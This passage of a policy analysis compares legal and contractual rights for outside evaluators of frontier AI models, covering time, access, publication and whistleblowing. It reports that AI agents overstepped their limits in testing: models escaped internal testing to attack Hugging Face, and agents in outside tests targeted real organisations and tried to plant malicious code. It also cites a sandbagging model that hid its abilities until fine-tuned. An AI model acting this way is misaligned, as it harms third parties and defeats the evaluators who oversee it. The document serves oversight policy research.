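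The Act comes closer than the EU's code to giving outside evaluators a right of access. The auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But "materials" suggests documents and records, and the Act does not mention interviews with staff, experiments on a model or the computing power to run them.

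An auditor who is refused access also has no obvious way to obtain it. The Act creates no private right to sue, and only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act does not list refusing access as a violation, although the attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary materials does not meet the Act's requirements. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the largest developers earn far more than the threshold.

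The developer may require the auditor to keep information secret to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Some of these precautions resemble those that Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded assessments. But a ban on notes would seriously hinder an auditor who has to sign a detailed report on a large company's internal controls.

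The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and set out the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. Readers may be able to infer from this what the auditor did not see. Unlike British law on company auditors, the Act does not explicitly require the auditor to report missing information.

The developer then has 30 days to publish the report and a summary of the findings. It may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. It must also describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. These grounds for withholding information are narrower than those in Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, which covers non-public information in general.

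The state receives the redacted report too, and section 10 gives no Illinois body an explicit right to the full version. An official who doubted a redaction would have only the developer's description of what was missing. The Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators routinely get the full audit report.

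The Act requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved when they release a model. A developer could presumably report that no outside evaluators were involved. The Act also does not count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deploying it, so sharing an early checkpoint with METR would not trigger the reporting duties that come with a release.

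### California, New York and the federal government

California enacted its law on advanced AI in September 2025, and New York followed in December. Both laws require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. These duties fall mostly on the developer. Neither state has a counterpart to the Illinois audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so neither law gives an auditor a right to see the company's records.

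At the federal level, the White House Accord of September 2026 includes deadlines for outside auditors and minimum standards. Its promises are voluntary, so an auditor hired under it would still need a contract to have any enforceable rights against the company.

Federal rules could replace parts of the Illinois system. Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated. The federal text must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter.

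The AI Security and Innovation Act and the British amendment both concern government bodies, so they would do little for private evaluators.

### Whistleblowers who work for the evaluator

Whistleblower laws usually protect employees from their employer, but an evaluator's staff have more to fear from the developer, which could sue them or stop working with the evaluator. Whether a law covers these staff depends on whom it defines as protected.

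The Illinois Act protects a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". The definition does not specify the employer, so read literally, it could include a METR researcher who assesses whether a model might escape its developer's control. Section 20 forbids a developer to enter into or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting certain dangers to the state or a federal authority. If the researcher is covered, section 20 would override any part of their NDA that bars these reports and would act as a disclosure gateway.

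The rest of section 20 suggests a narrower reading. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, for example by posting notices in their own workplaces, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints. These duties make most sense if covered employees are the developer's own staff. An auditor who checks paperwork may also fail to qualify because it may not be "responsible" for assessing the risk of incidents. No court has yet interpreted the Act, so an evaluator would be unwise to rely on the broad reading without a matching clause in its contract.

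Even on that reading, the Act protects only a person who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It does not protect telling a journalist. The Act also exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but this is a drafting error, because the whistleblowing rules are in section 20. A cautious employee might therefore worry that a report could become public.

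European law is more promising. The EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act, and it protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers as well as its own employees. It probably covers the staff of an evaluator that the developer has hired, but it is less clear whether it covers unpaid evaluators. The directive protects reports about breaches of the law, so it might not help someone who finds a dangerous ability in a model whose developer has complied with the law.

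The code of practice uses broader language. Measure 8.3 describes a company with a healthy risk culture as one that does not retaliate against "any person" who acquires information about systemic risks through work for the company and gives it to the authorities. That phrase could include an evaluator, but non-retaliation is one of several examples of good practice rather than a separate promise. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wrote in July 2025 that EU law still had a gap in whistleblower protection.

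### The rules compared

The table covers the three sets of terms with the most detail on the evaluator's position. "Empty" means that the text contains no rule for the evaluator on that point.

| Question | EU code, before release (voluntary) | EU code, after release (voluntary) | Illinois SB 315 (enacted, audits from 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access? | The developer, which promises "adequate" access | The developer, using published selection criteria | The statute, for "materials reasonably necessary"; only the attorney general can enforce it |
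| For how long? | Long enough for the work, with 20 business days as an example | Empty | Empty; the audit is annual, with no minimum length |
| Who controls publication? | The evaluator, subject to its confidentiality agreement | The evaluator, after a delay of normally no more than 30 business days | The developer publishes the auditor's report and must explain its redactions |
| Who else may be told? | The AI Office, through the developer's Model Report or directly if the developer arranges it | Anyone, once the delay is over | Empty for the auditor; the developer sends the state a redacted copy |
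| What punishes a breach? | Enforcement against the developer under the AI Act | Enforcement against the developer under the AI Act | Penalties on the developer of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| What protects the tester? | A ban on storing or analysing its tests without permission; empty on lawsuits | A safe harbour against legal and technical retaliation | A ban on fees that depend on the result; empty on lawsuits, unless "covered employee" includes the auditor's staff |

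## What a statute could change in time, access and publication

To give evaluators of unreleased models rights they could enforce themselves, a legislature would need separate rules for time, access and publication, because a developer can grant one freely and still undermine the evaluation by withholding another.

### Time

If a developer's release date leaves too little time for testing, the evaluator can only run a shortened test or decline, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. A statute could set a minimum testing period, or it could let the release go ahead but require the developer to publish a statement that testing was incomplete.

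The following example, with invented numbers, compares these two rules with an ordinary contract. An evaluator needs 25 working days to find out how well a model can hack, and the developer plans to release the model in 15. The evaluator needs 5 days to connect its software and adapt its tasks, 10 to run the main tests, 6 to fine-tune the model and repeat failed tests, and 4 to check and write up the results. Each working day of delay costs the developer $4 million.

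The evaluator has 15 days under a contract that guarantees no particular period. Preparation and checking leave it 6 days for the main tests and none for fine-tuning. It would therefore have little chance of catching a model that hides its abilities until someone fine-tunes it, as one of the models in the British auditing game did.

A better contract could promise the evaluator 25 days before release. But if the developer released the model on day 15 anyway, an unpaid evaluator could probably claim only its wasted costs, say $200,000, while the developer would have saved $40 million by not waiting. The evaluator could ask a court to stop the release, but few nonprofits would want to sue a company whose next model they hope to test. If the developer agreed, the contract could also set a large payment for each missing day, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty.

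A legal minimum of 20 working days, the figure in the EU's code, would delay the release by 5 days and cost the developer $20 million. The evaluator could finish the main tests but would have only one day for fine-tuning. A minimum of 25 days would be long enough, but it would also hold up a small update that needed a week of testing. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a quarter of what one day's delay costs this developer, so enforcing the minimum would require much larger fines or a ban on release until the period had passed.

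A developer that knew about the minimum could avoid the delay by giving access 5 days earlier, so the law would also have to reserve some days for the final version.

Under the duty to publish, the evaluator would file a test plan before starting, and the developer would release the model on day 15. That day, the developer would have to publish the evaluator's statement that it had done 6 of the 10 days of main tests and no fine-tuning, and therefore could not rule out hidden hacking abilities. The developer would also have to keep access open so the evaluator could do the remaining 10 days of testing after release.

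| | Ordinary contract | 20-day legal minimum | Duty to publish that testing was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Day 15 | Day 20, or as planned if access starts 5 days earlier | Day 15 |
| Main tests done before release | 6 of 10 days | 10 of 10 days | 6 of 10 days |
| Fine-tuning and repeats done before release | None | 1 of 6 days | None |
| Cost of delay | None | Up to $20 million | None |
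| What the public learns on release day | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing extra, unless the law also covers publication | Which tests are unfinished and why they matter |

The main objection to a duty to publish is that evaluators could exaggerate the time they need, until nearly every model came with a warning and readers stopped noticing the warnings. Filing a test plan in advance would help, because other experts could judge whether 25 days was a reasonable request. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar practice, pre-registration, in which auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results.

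A duty to publish seems the better general rule, because it adapts to the test and places almost no burden on a careful developer. A minimum testing period makes more sense for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall those weights if the last ten days of testing go badly, whereas a developer can withdraw a model it hosts.

Neither rule would have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models carried it out during internal testing. For such risks, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by evaluators who work inside the company all the time. American regulators already do this in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps staff on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. In the example, an evaluator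 already inside the company could skip most of the five days of preparation. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may become less willing to criticise them, so Charnock and colleagues suggest having the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings.

### Access

Under most current agreements, the developer can refuse an evaluator's request during a test, and the evaluator cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. A statute could entitle the evaluator to whatever it reasonably needs to answer an agreed question, and set short deadlines for settling disputes.

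If the evaluator asked to fine-tune the model, for example, a statute might give the developer two working days to agree, offer a safer way of getting the same evidence, or refuse with written reasons. If the evaluator objected, a technical referee appointed by a public authority would decide within another three days. The referee might order the developer to run the training itself, on the evaluator's data, and hand over the scores. Any minimum testing period would pause in the meantime, so the developer could not use the dispute to shorten testing.

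The referee is the important part of this rule because the Illinois Act, which already uses the words "reasonably necessary", provides no quick way to decide what they cover. A court might take longer than the whole evaluation. Brundage and colleagues also want fast, independent mediation. They would have auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification, which means treating the refusal as a reason to doubt the company's claim. For example, an evaluator who was refused the access needed to fine-tune the model would report that the model might be hiding its abilities. Auditors could apply this sanction without going to court, and a contract could also include it.

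When access depends on the developer's permission, even an unreasonable refusal stands, and an evaluator such as Transluce can at most report it afterwards. But requiring permission also lets developers turn away testers they consider careless, which they have good reasons to want.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, gives the fullest account of those reasons. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The study rates seven kinds of access against risks such as theft of the model, accidental leaks, and login details that still work after a test has ended. It rates the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. An attacker with that ability could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor.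 Prompting the model and seeing evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, though prompts can still help someone copy a model or find ways around its safeguards.

This creates a conflict, because the study counts fine-tuning as a way of changing a model's internals, and fine-tuning exposed the sandbagging model in the British game. But much of the danger depends on which copy the tester changes. A backdoor in a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards would never reach users. The tester could still train that copy to help with an attack, so the copy would need to stay in a closed environment. Hurel and colleagues list "sandboxed fine-tuning" among their recommended controls, along with login details that expire automatically and a security assessment of evaluators before they get access.

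The ratings come from expert judgment, and the study describes them as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Most of its examples did not involve outside evaluators. In one that comes close, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues conclude that third-party access needs protections suited to each kind of test, "not a blanket restriction". Charnock and colleagues add that outside evaluators could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, since a contract can make evaluators wait before joining a competitor, while employees may be able to do so immediately.

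Outside testing can also create security problems other than leaks. In July 2026, models in two sets of outside hacking tests acted on the public internet. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its AI agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer stopped it. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation, and its general security systems raised the alarm three days after the behaviour began. Staff then contained it within about an hour.

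The other tester was Irregular, a private company that meant to keep its tests offline. OpenAI (2026) reported that a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet, where an OpenAI model broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

These incidents are a good argument against an unconditional right of access, but a weaker one for letting developers decide who gets access. Both testers were working with OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI promised only afterwards to review how it agrees with testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and when to stop. Keeping the tests in-house would not have removed the danger either, since the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own testing.

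A statute could give testers a right of access only if they follow containment rules. The rules might require them to watch the tests live, tell the developer about an incident within a day, and keep models offline unless they can justify a connection. AISI told OpenAI about its incident on 3 August, six days after detecting it, though it may have needed some of that time to work out what each model had done. The law could also let a developer suspend access immediately in an emergency, provided it justified the suspension to the referee within a few days.

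Legal status alone would not make a tester safe. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) already work under official secrecy law, but that law controls what people disclose rather than what a model does. AISI has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time, and it planned to have METR review the incident. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and remaining work.

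### Publication

An evaluator that publishes without the developer's permission may break its NDA, so the developer decides how much of the evidence leaves the company. A statute could divide the evaluator's findings into three tiers.

1. The developer gets the full findings, including the details it needs to repair any flaws. It has a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to correct errors and request redactions.
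2. A public authority gets the same findings at the same time, without redactions. Its staff must keep them secret, under a rule like the one for skilled persons in British finance.
3. The public gets a report that the evaluator has written. The developer may remove only material on a short list, such as trade secrets, security details and personal data. The report marks every cut, gives the legal ground for it and states whether it affects the conclusions.

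The referee would settle disputes about redactions. A disputed passage would stay out until the referee decided, but the developer could not delay the rest of the report. Marking every cut would improve even on METR's reports. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's Frontier Risk Report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. They also note that in the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms.

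The tiers would have affected three known cases differently. In the first, OpenAI had METR delete a comparison between the published gpt-oss paper and an earlier draft. The authority would have seen the comparison and could have asked OpenAI for the thresholds it said it had fixed in advance. OpenAI could have kept the comparison from the public only by showing that it revealed something on the list, and the use of a draft would not have been reason enough.

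In the second case, METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, the public would have gained much less. The law would probably have allowed many of Anthropic's redactions as trade secrets, and METR had already described the important ones. The main gain would have been in the second tier, because an authority could have asked other experts whether the hidden evidence supported METR's estimate that the speed of progress had doubled. The House of Commons committee would have benefited only if the law had let the authority share the evidence with it, which an American authority might have had no power to do. A law could also make commercial redactions expire after a few years, when the information would probably be worth less to competitors.

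The tiers would make the most difference in the third case, the ban on Transluce's publishing results from OpenAI's internal-only models. Those results now go to OpenAI and its board committee. Under the statute they would also go to the authority, and the public report would have to state that Transluce had tested an unreleased model and what Transluce concluded about the risk. OpenAI could still remove details that revealed how the model worked or when it might go on sale.

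The authority might leak the findings or have to hand them over. Courts can order the disclosure of confidential reports, and Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that had to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. But a statute, unlike a private contract, can exempt the findings from public-records requests, as an Illinois law did for unredacted audit reports, and can limit their use in lawsuits.

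More seriously, the authority might do nothing, or politicians might silence it, as they did when the American institute had to stop publishing its model assessments. The law should let the evaluator publish the third tier without the authority's approval and require the authority to reply to a serious warning within a set time. Neither rule would make a reluctant government act, but the public would at least have the evaluator's conclusion.

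### How far better contracts could go

Almost all of these rules could go into a contract instead. Contracts can also improve faster than most legislatures could write and revise a law, as OpenAI's publication terms did between 2025 and the Transluce pilot.

The most detailed proposal for better contracts comes from Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research organisation. They want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's senior risk assessors or alignment researchers. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and the developer would say which recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out. The developer could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. A named senior employee would be accountable for the developer's response, and unresolved concerns could go to the board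 and, eventually, the government.

A developer that signed such a contract would give its evaluators more than the Illinois Act gives auditors. Cooperation can also get results faster than enforcement. When METR found a fault that left some activity by Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, although it had no legal duty to do so.

The effect of a redaction clause would still depend heavily on its wording. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers redact material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to third parties or important for security, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive material could cover most of what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

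Brundage and colleagues proposed a broader auditing system in January 2026. Their auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of its best-known model can miss a riskier one that only staff use. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The auditor would state how much assurance the audit provides, and the audit's conclusions would lapse when the systems changed significantly. The full report would go to the board, relevant executives and, in some cases, a regulator. The company could publish a summary if the auditor confirmed that it was fair. The third tier described above gives the evaluator more control, because a company that writes the summary can choose what to emphasise.

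None of these contracts can bind a developer that declines to sign. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may also prefer one-off assessments when they expect good results. Voluntary testing can put the more open company at a disadvantage, because that company risks embarrassment and lawsuits over what the evaluator finds, while a rival that admits no evaluators avoids both. A statute would put both companies in the same position, at least within the country's jurisdiction.

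A contract also cannot impose duties on anyone who has not signed it. It can permit an evaluator to warn a regulator, but it cannot require the regulator to keep the warning secret or act on it. Charnock and colleagues accept that a route to government may be hard to establish while assessments remain voluntary.

Customers and insurers could pressure developers that refuse to sign. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before buying AI for fields such as health and defence, which would make audits a condition of those sales without a general law. But such pressure works only on companies that want to sell something. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that does not prioritize outside deployment, and conclude that legal mandates would hedge against weak market pressure.

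The White House Accord is an early test of the voluntary approach. When the companies signed it in September, President Trump said they were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the arrangement as self-regulatory. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. If the auditors' contracts grant only narrow access and include broad redaction clauses, the case for a statute will be stronger.

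At least one developer's chief executive, Amodei, wants a law. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called in June 2026 for compulsory testing by qualified third parties. The Decoder reports that the tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and that a government agency could block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks. That power goes further than any of the rules above, which would give evaluators time, access and freedom to speak about their findings but leave the decision to release with the developer.

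### Objections to legal status

Evaluators also have reasons to be wary of a statute. If it copied the rules for sworn researchers, a leak could mean years in prison. A large accounting firm can pay lawyers to keep its staff within such rules, but a nonprofit with a dozen employees may decide that the work isn't worth the risk. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors with little money may also turn down the riskiest systems, for instance because a company might sue if a critical report lowered its share price.

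A legislature could reduce this problem by reserving criminal penalties for deliberate leaks and punishing careless ones with fines or loss of accreditation. It could also protect evaluators from lawsuits over good-faith work. Brundage and colleagues support such a safe harbour only for auditors who follow established good practice, and they warn against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable for harm.

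Accreditation could shrink an already small pool of evaluators. It tends to require written procedures, security certificates and insurance, which large auditing firms have and small research groups often lack. Yet the small groups may be the ones that know how to find a sandbagging model. But without accreditation, a developer could hire whoever asked the fewest questions. A working auditor makes this argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), saying that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Both have a commercial interest in the answer, and Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, but the danger they describe is real.

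Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels and training academics, who already have many of the necessary skills. They would also let unaccredited specialists do limited technical work within an audit. This would keep small groups involved, but as subcontractors they would have less control over the final report.

Companies or a government could gain influence over the accrediting body. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people from outside the AI and auditing industries have significant representation on its board, that its money come from several sources, and that more than one government appoint members. They also note that traditional standards take years to update, while AI can change within months. The statute should therefore set the goals and leave the testing methods to the body, which could revise them more often.

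A legal minimum may also become the norm. A developer that now gives evaluators five weeks could cut this to 20 working days and truthfully say that it had obeyed the law. This risk is small for testing time at present, because nearly all the disclosed periods are shorter than 20 working days. It is greater for access, where developers might provide only the items the statute lists. A right to what the evaluator reasonably needs avoids this better than a fixed list, and the statute could state that contracts may always promise more.

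Licensing could also restrict speech. Many people now test released models and publish what they find without asking permission. A law that let only accredited evaluators publish safety assessments would silence many of them and might violate the US First Amendment. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), where the government tried to stop a man from publishing investment newsletters after it had revoked his company's registration as an adviser. The court avoided the constitutional question by deciding that the licensing law did not cover newsletters that gave no personal advice. A statute for AI evaluators could avoid the question by requiring accreditation only for the legal right to see confidential systems, and by applying its secrecy rules only to what evaluators learned through that right.
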